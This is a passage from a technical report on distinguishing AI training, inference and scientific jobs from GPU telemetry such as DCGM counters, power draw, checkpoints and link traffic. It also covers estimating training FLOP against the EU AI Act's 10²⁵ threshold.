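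| Load relative to the GPU's capacity | Prefill GPU | Decode GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 133 W | 448 W |
| Half | 416 W | 677 W |
| Full | 692 W | 678 W |

A decode GPU draws a lot of power even at light load, probably because it has to read all the weights at every decoding step, even when serving only a few users. A prefill GPU can finish a prompt quickly and then sit idle. At full load, the two differ by only 14 watts, so an observer with only average power readings could tell them apart when traffic is light but not when it is heavy.

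Running the phases on separate GPUs also changes total power draw. *A Matter of Stages* (2026) tested models that accept images, using different GPUs for image processing, prefill and decode. For Qwen3-VL at four requests per second, the GPUs together averaged 511.5 watts, compared with 789.1 watts when every GPU handled all three stages. At 20 requests per second, the averages were closer, at 814.9 and 945.4 watts, because the dedicated GPUs spent less time idle. A power threshold set on one arrangement could therefore be wrong for the other, even with the same model and users.

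Moving the KV cache from prefill GPUs to decode GPUs adds traffic over NVLink, PCIe or the network. For a 4,000-token prompt in Llama-3-70B, *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* puts the transfer at 1.3 GB. A server handling two such prompts a second would send about 2.6 GB/s, less than 1% of the H100 NVL's NVLink bandwidth. This traffic should flow mostly in one direction, whereas GPUs that exchange gradients both send and receive. An observer with DCGM readings from both ends could use this difference to help tell the two apart.

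A dedicated prefill GPU is the serving hardware most easily mistaken for a training GPU. Yan and colleagues modeled its compute throughput at 67% of peak while it processes prompts. Pedersen and colleagues' H100 training jobs averaged 25%, so a rule that treated high tensor activity as training could flag a busy prefill server and miss many training runs.

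## Training models on multi-GPU nodes, including reinforcement learning

Training follows a regular pattern over time that may identify it better than its average tensor activity does. Every step repeats the same phases, and every few minutes or hours the job pauses to save or test the model. The sampling rate mainly determines how much of this pattern an observer can see.

### Averages over a minute

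In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained models on a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory and recorded its power draw once a minute. For comparison, they ran a stress test that only multiplies matrices.

| Job | Average GPU utilization | Median server power |
|---|---|---|
| None (idle) | Not reported | 1.86 kW |
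| ResNet-152 image classifier, batches of 512 images | 36% | 4.68 kW |
| ResNet-152 image classifier, batches of 4,096 images | 77% | 6.26 kW |
| Llama2-13b language model | 93% | 7.92 kW |
| GPU stress test | 100% | 7.97 kW |

The Llama run trained an existing model to answer questions about pictures. It updated all the language model's weights, so each step involved the same kind of work as pretraining, which trains a new model from scratch on a very large dataset.

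The Llama run and the stress test differ by only 50 watts out of nearly 8,000. The two ResNet runs differ by 1,580 watts, although only the batch size changed. A threshold low enough to catch the small-batch run would also catch many inference servers. But developers have a reason to avoid running at such low power, since the larger batch cut the training time from more than 26 hours to about five and used a quarter of the energy.

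Microsoft's 2023 POLCA study found that training clusters left only about 3% of their power capacity unused at peak, compared with about 21% for inference clusters. That gap arises because all the GPUs in a training run peak together, while inference servers peak at different times. It is much less useful for judging whether a single server is training or running inference. For *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues served Llama-3 70B on four H100s at the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Under heavy load, the power draw of the server's processors leveled off at about 2.8 kW, or 80% of their rated maximum. The Llama training run at Brookhaven drew 78% of its own server's rating. The two ratings don't cover exactly the same components, but average power clearly wouldn't tell these jobs apart.

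### One training step in order

Some training steps take less than a second. For *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training*, Andersen, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on a single H100 and saved an 18 GiB checkpoint (a copy of the training state) every 100 steps. With saving in the background, training ran at 89% of its normal speed and wrote up to 23 TB a day, or one checkpoint every 73 seconds. This implies about 0.65 seconds per step without saving.

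The forward and backward passes take up nearly all of this time. The backward pass needs twice as many FLOP, so the forward pass should last roughly 0.2 seconds and the backward pass 0.4. Tensor activity should be high in both, so the boundary between them would be hard to see even at DCGM's fastest sampling rate. *Chopper* (2025), a profiling tool for language-model training, can attribute counter readings to particular operations and layers by aligning them with a trace of the running program, which a provider that sees only the counters does not have.

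If several GPUs are training copies of the same model, the gradient exchange comes next. In ring all-reduce, a common method, each of n GPUs sends, and also receives, the following amount of data:

2 × (n − 1) / n × size of the gradients

A model with 8 billion weights has 16 GB of gradients at two bytes each, so on an eight-GPU server each GPU sends and receives 28 GB per step. NVLink on the standard H100 carries 450 GB/s in each direction, so the exchange takes at least 62 milliseconds. When training spans many servers, each server has to send close to 32 GB, which would take about 2.6 seconds over a 100-gigabit connection or 0.08 seconds over eight 400-gigabit ports.

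Traffic between servers normally crosses PCIe to reach the network cards, so it appears in the PCIe readings. Traffic inside a server uses NVLink, which isn't among the nine NVML inputs of Rahman and Tajdari's training detector. Those inputs could therefore show gradient exchange when a job runs on many servers but miss it when a job runs on one.

*Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how different ways of splitting large models affect traffic. The tests used 64 H100s, 32 H200s and 32 AMD MI250s, and models with 30 to 175 billion weights. Tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across several GPUs, caused heavy traffic and lower power draw. Pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU a group of whole layers, caused less traffic and concentrated it on the GPUs where one group hands over to the next. Dense models spent more than half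 of their kernel time on computation, while communication dominated in mixture-of-experts models. Training a mixture-of-experts model could therefore show modest tensor activity and very busy links.

Developers also try to hide the time the exchange takes by starting it during the backward pass. When Go and colleagues did this with Llama3-70B, the run had short communication operations mixed with computation instead of long communication kernels. An observer looking for a pause in tensor activity followed by a burst of traffic might find neither.

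The optimizer update comes last. The checkpoint size in the Llama-3.2-3B run is six bytes per weight, which suggests that the weights and Adam's two running averages take two bytes each. For every weight, the GPU reads four numbers and writes back three, or 14 bytes. For 3.2 billion weights that is 45 GB, which takes about 22 milliseconds at this H100's bandwidth of 2 TB/s. During the update, DRAM activity should be high and tensor activity close to zero, but the update lasts less than 4% of the step.

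### What remains at one reading per second

DCGM's one-second readings are averages, and so is the H100's default power reading. Averaging weakens any cycle that is not much longer than the averaging period. If a cycle repeats f times per second, a one-second average keeps this share of its main swing:

|sin(πf) / (πf)|

Readings taken once per second can't correctly show a cycle shorter than two seconds. Such a cycle appears in the data as a slower one that doesn't exist.

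| Step length | Share of the swing that remains | Apparent cycle length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 s | 21% | 2.2 s |
| 1 s | 0% | None |
| 1.5 s | 41% | 3 s |
| 2.5 s | 76% | 2.5 s |
| 10 s | 98% | 10 s |

For the 0.65-second step, average tensor activity and the total number of bytes sent over the links are still accurate, but the separate bursts of traffic, the order of the phases and the optimizer update are lost. A longer step doesn't necessarily make the update visible, because developers often lengthen steps by processing more data in each one, which leaves the update as short as before. Large models have more weights to update, but developers usually divide that work among many GPUs. Seeing the update reliably requires much faster measurements, such as Gargiulo and Kulp's readings of the supply current.

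Many large training runs have steps long enough to see in power readings. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that the power swings of production jobs on H100 servers repeat at intervals of one second to tens of seconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the utility Dominion recorded a cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or 2.5 seconds, and at first mistook it for a stability problem on its grid. One reading per second would be enough to detect that cycle, but not cycles near one second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated steps of about one second and found that their detector needed at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

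*EasyRider* (2026) reports that big clusters may drop 80–95% of their electrical load within a fraction of a second at the end of a step. GPU utilization can still stay near 100%, because the operations that exchange gradients also run as kernels. Heim and colleagues' expectation of constant utilization therefore holds for NVML's coarse reading, but not for power measured several times a second.

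Averaging over long periods hides bursts in DCGM's counters too. *AIMeter* (2025) reports a 43-second run in which tensor activity averaged 20% but peaked at 94%, and DRAM activity averaged 18% but peaked at 95%.

### Checkpoints and evaluations

Pauses of many seconds are much easier to detect. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes 55 days of telemetry from a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs, most of which were training Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts language model with 102 billion weights. The operators collected DCGM readings every 30 seconds. GPU utilization stayed above 99% during stable training, apart from short dips about every 2 hours and 13 minutes. Each dip coincided with a burst of writes to storage as the job saved a checkpoint.

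Lablup estimated that saving a checkpoint took 18 seconds during the main part of pretraining. It inferred this from the number of consecutive readings with heavy writing, because the readings were 30 seconds apart, too far apart to time a save directly. The gap between checkpoints was steady within a phase of training but changed between phases, rising to 3.3 hours when the engineers switched to longer texts and falling to 1.4 hours in the final phase. A detector set to one fixed interval would have missed the change.

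The storage traffic may be more revealing than the dip. Each checkpoint was 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes per weight, close to the 12 bytes needed to store each weight and Adam's two averages as 32-bit numbers. An inference server would rarely need to write a file several times the size of its model every two hours. An observer could estimate the model's size from the checkpoint, but the estimate could be off by a factor of two, since the Llama-3.2-3B run used six bytes per weight. On the Solar Open cluster, storage had its own network, so a provider could in principle measure these writes without any agent on the customer's machines.

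Storage reads reveal much less about language-model training. Each of Solar Open's servers loaded about 200 GB in roughly the first 25 minutes of a session and then read almost nothing from storage. Andersen and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B needed less than 50 KiB of text per second to keep an H100 busy. In medical imaging, by contrast, decoding the scans on the host computer took up to 83% of the time per batch, so the GPU could spend much of a run waiting.

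The software also affects how visible a checkpoint is. A synchronous save stops training until the file is in storage. An asynchronous save copies the data to the host's memory, then lets training continue while it writes the file. The throughput figures for Llama-3.2-3B imply that each synchronous save delayed training by about 28 seconds and each asynchronous save by about 8.

Developers also pause training to evaluate the model, which involves running inference within the training job. Vercellino and colleagues recorded power every 0.1 seconds while training Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 64 H100s. Total power varied between about 12 and 48 kW, with the widest swings during evaluations, when the model generated test images. A classifier given data from only an evaluation period could reasonably label it inference.

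### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a new task. If it updates every weight, as in the Llama run at Brookhaven, the counter readings should be similar to those in pretraining, and the main difference is how many GPUs the job uses and for how long. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices beside each large one, changes the readings more. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer with a rank of 16, the small matrices measure 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and together have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the original 16.8 million.

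Freezing most of a model's weights can shrink the gradient exchange, the optimizer update and the checkpoint by around 99%, but it cuts the arithmetic by only about a third, from about six FLOP per weight and token to about four. The forward pass still uses the whole model. The backward pass still carries gradients back through every layer, but it skips the gradients for the frozen weights, which removes one of its two large multiplications. It therefore takes about as long as the forward pass instead of twice as long.

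If the model fits on one GPU, LoRA training consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, much like the work of a busy prefill server. A detector that relied on gradient traffic or checkpoints could miss this training.

Fine-tuning larger models with LoRA can still produce heavy traffic. Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 70B with LoRA on 8 to 64 H100s. Their software divided the model among the GPUs and kept part of the training state in the host computers' memory, so data had to move during every step even though most weights never changed. Power fell during communication and rose during computation, and the swings became more pronounced with more servers. The job also paused every 48 steps to evaluate the model, which happened five times in half an hour on 64 GPUs.

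Go and colleagues found that LoRA lowered GPU power and temperature and was more than ten times as efficient as full training. They attribute most of the gain to training fewer weights and exchanging less gradient data. The reduction in FLOP could explain a factor of only about 1.5, and the LoRA runs used a different dataset, so the tenfold figure doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA.

### Reinforcement learning

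Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a program or another model scores them. According to *CTRL* (2026), the software then computes how likely the answers are under a fixed reference model, runs the forward and backward passes, and updates the weights. The GPUs that generate text receive the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

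In reinforcement learning, generating answers often takes most of the time. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured generation at 84% of the time for a model learning to code and 91% for one learning mathematics, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. The share exceeded 95% when the limit was 32,000 tokens or more. *RollPacker* (2025) found that generation took about 70% of the time for Qwen2.5-14B on 32 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The training phase took 21–23%, and scoring the answers took the rest. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports 70–80% for generation in typical jobs.

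A more recent paper, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), reports lower figures for the first 60 steps of a Qwen3-32B run. Generation took 49% of the time when prompts and answers had the same lengths as in real user traffic, and 58% with longer reasoning. Answer length clearly has a large effect, but these studies also used different models, software and tasks, so the lower figures don't prove that generation's share has fallen over time.

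During generation, the counters mostly show decode and long idle periods. If training can't continue until all the answers are ready, GPUs with short answers wait for those with long ones. In one of *CTRL*'s workloads, the median answer had 8,519 tokens, but 19% of answers reached the 16,000-token limit. *RollPacker* recorded SM utilization of nearly 80% at the start of generation, before it fell to zero on one GPU after another. In *History Rhymes*, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. *Fast LLM Post-training* estimates that waiting for the slowest worker wasted half of all GPU time.

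The GPUs start together, go idle one by one, and then all become busy with training. Offline inference on a large batch of documents could produce the first two parts of this pattern, but not the third.

Some systems have no such pattern. *CTRL* runs generation and training on the same GPUs at the same time, so a reading combines decode with forward and backward passes. Other systems use separate GPUs for generation and training, and the GPUs that generate text may look like ordinary inference servers throughout the run. A scoring model can add more inference. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) describes runs in which a second language model generates reasoning about each answer before scoring it. In one setup, the model in training had 7 billion weights and the scoring model had 30 billion.

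### What a classifier should call a reinforcement-learning run

A reinforcement-learning run is training because it produces a model with new weights, and generation is part of that process. A window of 5 to 60 seconds may contain only decode, in which case "inference" accurately describes that window but not the whole job. In the *RollPacker* runs, training took less than a quarter of the time, so a classifier that labeled every window correctly and then took a majority vote would wrongly label the job inference.

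In reinforcement learning, generation accounts for only about 20% of the FLOP, even if it takes 70% of the time. Generating a token with a dense model takes about two FLOP per weight, training on that token takes about six, and a reference model of the same size adds two. This estimate leaves out prompts, attention and the scoring model.

Labeling a job as training whenever a single window looks like training would cause too many false alarms. If each one-minute window had a 5% false-positive rate and errors were independent, an inference server would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in an hour. A better rule would look for training windows that recur between stretches of decode. It should also group all of a job's GPUs, as NVIDIA Run:ai does, so that the ones generating text aren't judged separately.

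Repeated incoming transfers of about the same size as the model would also suggest reinforcement learning, even if the GPU itself only runs inference. GPUs that generate text for reinforcement learning need a fresh copy of the weights after each update, or after every few updates if the system tolerates slightly outdated weights. An ordinary inference server loads its weights once, when it starts. None of these studies tested whether such transfers reliably identify reinforcement learning, and developers could make them smaller, for example by training with LoRA.

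### Adding up FLOP over a training run

Telemetry could also help establish how much computation a training run used. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings additional obligations for its developer. An H100 has a peak of 989 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At a tensor activity of 0.45 for 30 days, it performs:

989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.45 × 2,592,000 s ≈ 1.15 × 10²¹ FLOP

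Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in that time would take about 8,700 such GPUs, assuming 16-bit numbers and the maximum tensor-core clock of 1,830 MHz. Other assumptions would change the number considerably.

| Number format and clock | FLOP per GPU in 30 days | GPUs needed for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit at the maximum clock | 1.15 × 10²¹ | 8,700 |
| 16-bit at 74% of the maximum clock | 0.85 × 10²¹ | 11,700 |
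| FP8 at the maximum clock | 2.31 × 10²¹ | 4,300 |

The 74% comes from Pedersen and colleagues' test of nonstop matrix multiplication. A GPU whose tensor cores are active less than half the time would probably run faster, so the second row is a cautious lower estimate. Real runs may also use more than one number format, as Solar Open's training did when it mixed FP8 with a 16-bit format.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate their training computation from the hardware they used:

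C = N × L × H × U

C is the total FLOP, N the number of GPUs, L the time in seconds, H the peak FLOP/s of each GPU, and U the average utilization. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model for 370,000 H100 GPU-hours at an assumed 50% utilization takes about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is the calculation above with U in place of tensor activity, and it works only if U is the share of peak FLOP/s that the GPUs achieved. A developer who used GPU utilization instead might enter 99%, as on the Solar Open cluster, and get more than twice the result that a tensor activity of 0.45 would give. Even 50% may be too high, since Pedersen and colleagues' H100 jobs averaged 25%. At 25%, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days would take about 15,600 GPUs.

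The European Commission counts every operation equally, including FP8 operations, and accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate. But if a provider doesn't know which format the job used, the factor-of-two uncertainty remains, which is far outside that margin.

Counters also record work that the Commission excludes. To save memory, developers often discard activations during the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the FLOP per weight and token from six to eight, so a counter-based total would be a third too high. That excess is 25% of the reported figure, which is most of the allowed error. The Commission also excludes evaluations and the training of reward models. Steps repeated after a failure may also inflate the total, but usually only slightly. Lablup counted 22.6 lost hours in 1,294 hours of training.

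The Commission counts the computation used to generate training data that isn't publicly available, even if the developer later discards some of that data. This appears to include the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. If so, a provider that classified the GPUs generating those answers as inference servers and left them out would underestimate the total. If it included them, the counters could overstate their useful work because of the padded rows that Siavashi and colleagues found in small-batch decode.

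A provider could reduce some of these uncertainties by asking the developer for the model's design, number format and batch size and checking the answers against the counters. *TokenJoule* (2026) suggests that such a check is feasible. It predicted memory traffic and tensor-core FLOP from a description of the job and compared the predictions with Nsight Compute measurements of 151 training and inference runs. The average error was 3.3% on A100s and 6.6% on H100s, but the models had at most 30 billion weights. Nsight Compute is also too slow for continuous monitoring, so a provider would have to use it on short samples or adapt the method to DCGM's running totals.

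## Scientific and other non-AI jobs on the Perlmutter supercomputer

Perlmutter is a supercomputer at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC). Scientists use it mainly to simulate things such as materials, molecules and subatomic particles. It has 1,792 GPU nodes (servers) with four A100s each. In *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, Cankur, Austin and colleagues (2025) analyzed DCGM readings from 75,703 jobs that ran on Perlmutter in March 2025. They didn't label the jobs as AI or non-AI, so their results show which parts of the chip the jobs used, but not how accurately the readings could identify AI jobs.

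### Matching readings to jobs

Perlmutter's monitoring software takes a reading from every GPU every 10 seconds. Each reading includes the time, node, GPU and counter values, but not the job. The job scheduler, Slurm, records when each job started and ended and which nodes it used. The researchers matched each reading to the job running on that node at that time. This works because Perlmutter gives every job whole nodes, so two jobs never share a GPU.

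The researchers then removed jobs shorter than three minutes, jobs run by staff, and jobs with average GPU utilization below 1%. Of the remaining jobs, 85% ran on a single node. The percentages below count every job equally, so a five-minute test on one node has the same weight as a two-day run on a thousand GPUs.

### Estimating arithmetic intensity from two counters

DCGM has no field for arithmetic intensity, but Cankur and colleagues estimated it by scaling each activity value by the hardware's peak:

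FP64 FLOP/s ≈ FP64 activity × peak FP64 FLOP/s

bytes/s ≈ DRAM activity × peak memory bandwidth

arithmetic intensity ≈ FP64 FLOP/s / bytes/s

NVIDIA (2020) lists the 40 GB A100's peak as 9.7 TFLOP/s for ordinary FP64 arithmetic and its memory bandwidth as 1,555 GB/s, so its balance point is 6.2 FLOP per byte. For example, a GPU with an FP64 activity of 0.20 and a DRAM activity of 0.50 does about 1.9 TFLOP/s and moves about 0.78 TB/s. Its arithmetic intensity is 2.5 FLOP per byte, which is below the balance point, so the reading counts as memory-bound. Each job got the label that applied to most of its readings. By this method, 88% of readings and 81% of jobs were memory-bound.

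The balance point is the ratio of the same two peaks, so they cancel out, and a reading counts as compute-bound whenever FP64 activity is higher than DRAM activity. A nearly idle GPU therefore counts as compute-bound if its FP64 activity is 0.02 and its DRAM activity is 0.01. Training a neural network at full speed on the tensor cores counts as memory-bound, because FP64 activity is then close to zero.

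The researchers also classified about 80% of jobs as memory-bound when they used the other pipelines' activity instead. Those figures have the same problem, because only 28% of jobs made noticeable use of the tensor cores. A test based on tensor activity would label nearly all the others memory-bound, whatever limited them.

In an earlier study of Perlmutter, *System-Wide Roofline Profiling*, Austin, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) avoided this by adding up the operations from all pipelines, counting an FP32 operation as half an FP64 operation and an FP16 operation as a quarter. They took readings every second in July 2024, and only 46% were memory-bound by this measure. The two studies also differ in sampling rate and in how they treated missing data, so combining the pipelines may not explain the whole gap. Still, the 81% figure is weak evidence about what limits scientific programs. Even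 strong evidence that they are memory-bound wouldn't help identify them, since language-model decode is memory-bound too.

The estimate has other errors. If a program mixes number formats, the memory traffic includes bytes for all of them, so the estimated intensity of any one format is too low. The formula also assumes that every operation is a combined multiply and add, which counts as two FLOP. A program that can't combine them does only half the estimated arithmetic. Austin and colleagues write that this makes the estimated intensity too low, but overestimating the FLOP would make it too high.

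When the researchers ran steady test loads, DCGM also reported exactly zero on every floating-point pipeline in about 15% of readings, while DRAM activity stayed normal. They didn't find the cause, though multiplexing can produce such zeros. They discarded all readings with this pattern, including any from jobs that really had paused their arithmetic to exchange or save data.

### Which pipelines the jobs used

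Cankur and colleagues counted a pipeline as used if its average activity over the whole job, across all the job's GPUs, exceeded 0.005 or the 5th percentile of all jobs, whichever was larger.

| Pipelines used | Jobs | Share of all jobs | Average GPU utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 only | 33,675 | 44% | 36% |
| Tensor and FP64 | 13,721 | 18% | 50% |
| FP32 only | 4,485 | 6% | 34% |
| Tensor only | 4,463 | 6% | 20% |
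| Tensor and FP32 | 2,694 | 4% | 46% |

Most of the remaining 22% of jobs didn't exceed the threshold for any pipeline. Only 178 jobs used the ordinary FP16 pipeline.

It's tempting to read the tensor-only jobs as Perlmutter's AI jobs, but the researchers warn that some of them probably used other pipelines at levels just below the threshold. Many also left most of their GPUs idle. The study measures how unevenly a job uses its GPUs with a spatial imbalance score, calculated for each minute and then averaged:

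spatial imbalance = 1 − total activity / (number of GPUs × activity of the busiest GPU)

A job that uses one GPU out of four scores 0.75. The median for tensor-only jobs was 0.56 and the upper quartile was exactly 0.75, so a sizable share of them probably used only one GPU. Averaging over four GPUs divides every activity value for such a job by four, which would help explain the low utilization and the missing FP32 activity. On Perlmutter, 12% of all four-GPU jobs never used three of their GPUs. A workload classifier should leave out GPUs that a job never uses.

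### Tensor cores in scientific programs

Nearly two-thirds of the jobs that used tensor cores also used the FP64 pipeline. This overlap is plausible because the A100's tensor cores can multiply 64-bit matrices at 19.5 TFLOP/s, twice the speed of its ordinary cores. One tensor instruction replaces eight ordinary ones, and programs can get the speedup by calling NVIDIA's libraries, according to NVIDIA's *Double-Precision Tensor Cores Speed High-Performance Computing*.

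NVIDIA's profiling manual defines tensor activity with reference to 16-bit and integer instructions only, which could suggest that the counter misses 64-bit work. Austin and colleagues' benchmarks indicate otherwise. They ran several programs on one node each and recorded which pipelines were active:

| Program | Purpose | Ordinary pipelines | Tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILC | Subatomic physics | FP64 and FP32, both memory-bound | Memory-bound |
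| BerkeleyGW Epsilon | Electrons in materials | FP64, memory-bound | Compute-bound |
| BerkeleyGW Sigma | Electrons in materials | FP64, compute-bound | Not used |
| LAMMPS | Molecular dynamics | FP64, compute-bound; FP32, memory-bound | None reported |
| DeepCAM | Training a neural network on climate data | FP16 and FP32, both memory-bound | Compute-bound |

BerkeleyGW Epsilon uses only 64-bit numbers and still produces tensor activity, so the counter includes 64-bit work. DeepCAM, the only AI program, was also the only one that used FP16 and the only one that didn't use FP64. One AI program isn't enough to establish how reliable that difference is. A model trained in TF32, for example, might use no FP16 at all, and NVIDIA designed the A100 so that AI software would use TF32 by default.

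The 2024 study's main result was that FP64 accounts for about two-thirds of all floating-point operations on Perlmutter. Nearly half of the operations it counted as FP64 ran on tensor cores, where the counter didn't show the number format. The researchers inferred that this work was 64-bit, partly because there was little ordinary FP16 activity alongside it, but TF32 training would also produce tensor-core activity with little ordinary FP16 activity.

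The total depends heavily on this assumption because the A100's tensor cores are 16 times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 64-bit ones (312 TFLOP/s against 19.5). In the study, tensor cores did 30% of all operations if their work was entirely 64-bit. If a tenth of the tensor activity was 16-bit instead, then 16-bit tensor operations made up a third of all the FLOP on Perlmutter.

Tensor activity was also usually low. In Austin and colleagues' slides, the median arithmetic intensity for tensor work was 0.2 FLOP per byte, compared with a balance point of 12.5, which implies that tensor activity was typically less than 2% of DRAM activity. Since a trace of tensor activity is therefore common in scientific computing, the amount is much more informative than whether there is any.

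DCGM's separate field for 64-bit tensor instructions could resolve much of this uncertainty, but neither study used it. The Kempner Institute's reference page describes the DMMA instruction as TF32 or FP32, although NVIDIA uses that name for 64-bit matrix multiplication. An operator who relied on the Kempner description might mistake a materials simulation for AI.

### What FP64 activity can establish

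The 44% of jobs that used only the FP64 pipeline were almost certainly not large-scale AI training. The evidence is their lack of tensor activity, and their FP64 activity adds little to it. At the threshold of 0.005, an A100 could do at most about 1.6 TFLOP/s of 16-bit tensor work. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days at that rate would take about 2.5 million GPUs, and Perlmutter has 7,168. A developer could train on the ordinary cores, but these are at most a quarter as fast as the tensor cores with 16-bit numbers, and the work would appear as FP16 or FP32 activity.

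FP64 activity helps explain what a job with little tensor activity is doing. Sustained 64-bit arithmetic is very rare in AI, so it is good evidence of a simulation or another numerical program.

The use of 64-bit arithmetic is much weaker evidence of a scientific job when the tensor cores are also busy. A GPU can exceed the threshold by running 64-bit arithmetic at full rate for only 18 seconds in an hour. A training job could do that while computing statistics, or a developer could add pointless 64-bit work to make training look scientific. Some researchers also run a simulation and train a model on its output within the same job.

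A job with no FP64 activity isn't necessarily an AI job either. Many simulations use 32-bit numbers where possible, and FP32 accounted for about a third of the operations in the 2024 study.

These ambiguities greatly affect any count of AI jobs. If every job that used tensor cores were AI, AI would make up 28% of the jobs on Perlmutter in March 2025. If only the tensor-core jobs without FP64 activity were AI, the share would be 9%. The true share could be outside this range, because some AI jobs probably didn't exceed the tensor threshold.

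### Power, links and steadiness

Across all jobs, average GPU utilization had a rank correlation of 0.78 with power draw, 0.77 with temperature and 0.76 with SM activity. (A rank correlation compares the order of the jobs, not the exact values.) SM activity correlated with power slightly more strongly than utilization did, at 0.83, and the same was true on the H100s at Aachen. Busy GPUs draw more power whatever the work is, so these correlations don't help separate AI jobs from scientific ones.

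NVLink traffic alone doesn't distinguish AI jobs from other jobs either. The amounts of data that jobs sent and received over NVLink had a correlation of 0.99. Gradient exchange produces this balance, but so do simulations that split a problem across GPUs.

Steadiness over time looks more promising. Cankur and colleagues measured it with a temporal imbalance score:

temporal imbalance = 1 − average GPU utilization / highest GPU utilization

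A GPU that stays at its peak throughout scores 0. Each job gets the score of its least steady GPU. The median was 0.60 for FP64-only jobs, 0.50 for tensor and FP64, 0.40 for tensor only, and 0.25 for tensor and FP32. Ordinary AI training would most likely fall into the last group.

Memory-bound jobs used more energy than compute-bound jobs with similar GPU-hours. The researchers suggest that this is because moving data takes more energy than arithmetic, but the compute-bound jobs may have used less energy mainly because their GPUs were idle most of the time. The median temporal imbalance of the compute-bound jobs was 0.89, so the least steady GPU in a typical job averaged only 11% of its peak utilization.

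Only one comparison of Perlmutter jobs uses AI labels, and the labels are rough. Cankur examined 345,154 jobs from late 2023 for the doctoral dissertation *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications* (2026), and labeled a job as machine learning if its launch command contained one of 18 keywords, such as "pytorch", "epoch" or "detection". The keywords matched 2.62% of the jobs. The temporal imbalance of these jobs was most often around 0.2, compared with around 0.9 for the others. Machine-learning jobs were also most common at the two extremes of GPU utilization, above 70% and below 10%.

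The keywords would miss an AI job launched with "python train.py" and would wrongly count a physics program for particle detection as AI. Such errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so the real difference in steadiness may be larger. But the jobs labeled as AI may also overrepresent certain kinds of AI work, and the labels don't separate training from inference.

Steadiness might be a more useful signal for larger jobs. On Perlmutter, the median GPU utilization of jobs with 512 or more GPUs was only about 20%, probably because the GPUs spent much of their time waiting for each other. The Solar Open training run, on a cluster of similar size, stayed above 99%. Policy proposals mostly concern large jobs, so this gap is worth testing with labeled data.

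### Newer GPUs and emulated FP64

The A100 is unusually fast at 64-bit arithmetic, and the same FP64 activity represents less computation on chips that are slower at it. NVIDIA's specifications give the H100 a peak of 67 TFLOP/s for 64-bit matrix operations, while the B300, a later chip built mainly for AI, reaches only a little over 1 TFLOP/s. An FP64 activity of 0.5 corresponds to nearly 5 TFLOP/s on an A100's ordinary cores but well under 1 TFLOP/s on a B300. A simulation moved to a B300 without changes would run slowly and keep the small FP64 pipeline very busy, so it would be easier to recognize.

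One alternative to accepting that slowdown is to emulate 64-bit matrix multiplication on the low-precision tensor cores. The software splits each 64-bit number into several short pieces, multiplies the pieces as 8-bit integers, and adds the results with the right scaling.

A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so a simple emulation scheme that splits it into seven-bit pieces needs eight of them. If the products too small to matter are left out, each 64-bit matrix multiplication takes 36 8-bit ones. An A100 can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so this would give at most about 17 TFLOP/s. That is slightly less than its tensor cores achieve with native 64-bit arithmetic, so emulation offers little benefit there. It makes much more sense on a chip with fast low-precision units and almost no FP64 hardware.

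Emulated work would appear in the counters as high tensor activity, much of it integer, and little FP64 activity. A classifier that followed NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence guidance and treated integer tensor activity as a sign of inference could mistake a chemistry simulation for a language-model server. The counters would also record 36 operations for each useful one, which would inflate estimates of total computation.

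However, this emulation only works for matrix multiplication. The FP64-only jobs on Perlmutter hardly used the tensor cores, even though the A100's tensor cores support FP64, which suggests that many of these programs don't rely heavily on large matrix multiplications. Those programs would probably keep using the FP64 pipeline. Emulation is a bigger problem for jobs like the 18% that combined tensor and FP64 activity, which were already the hardest to classify.

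### Cryptocurrency mining, rendering and video encoding

Neither Perlmutter study reports on mining, rendering or video encoding. The patterns below are expected from the design of the software and hardware, and would need to be confirmed by measurement.

| Workload | Tensor activity | DRAM activity | Other likely signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-heavy mining | None | Very high | Steady power, almost no link traffic |
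| Compute-heavy mining | None | Low | High activity in the FP32 field |
| Rendering | None, or short bursts | Varies with the scene | High FP32 activity, a cycle for each frame |
| Video encoding | None | Low to moderate | Busy encoder, mostly idle SMs |

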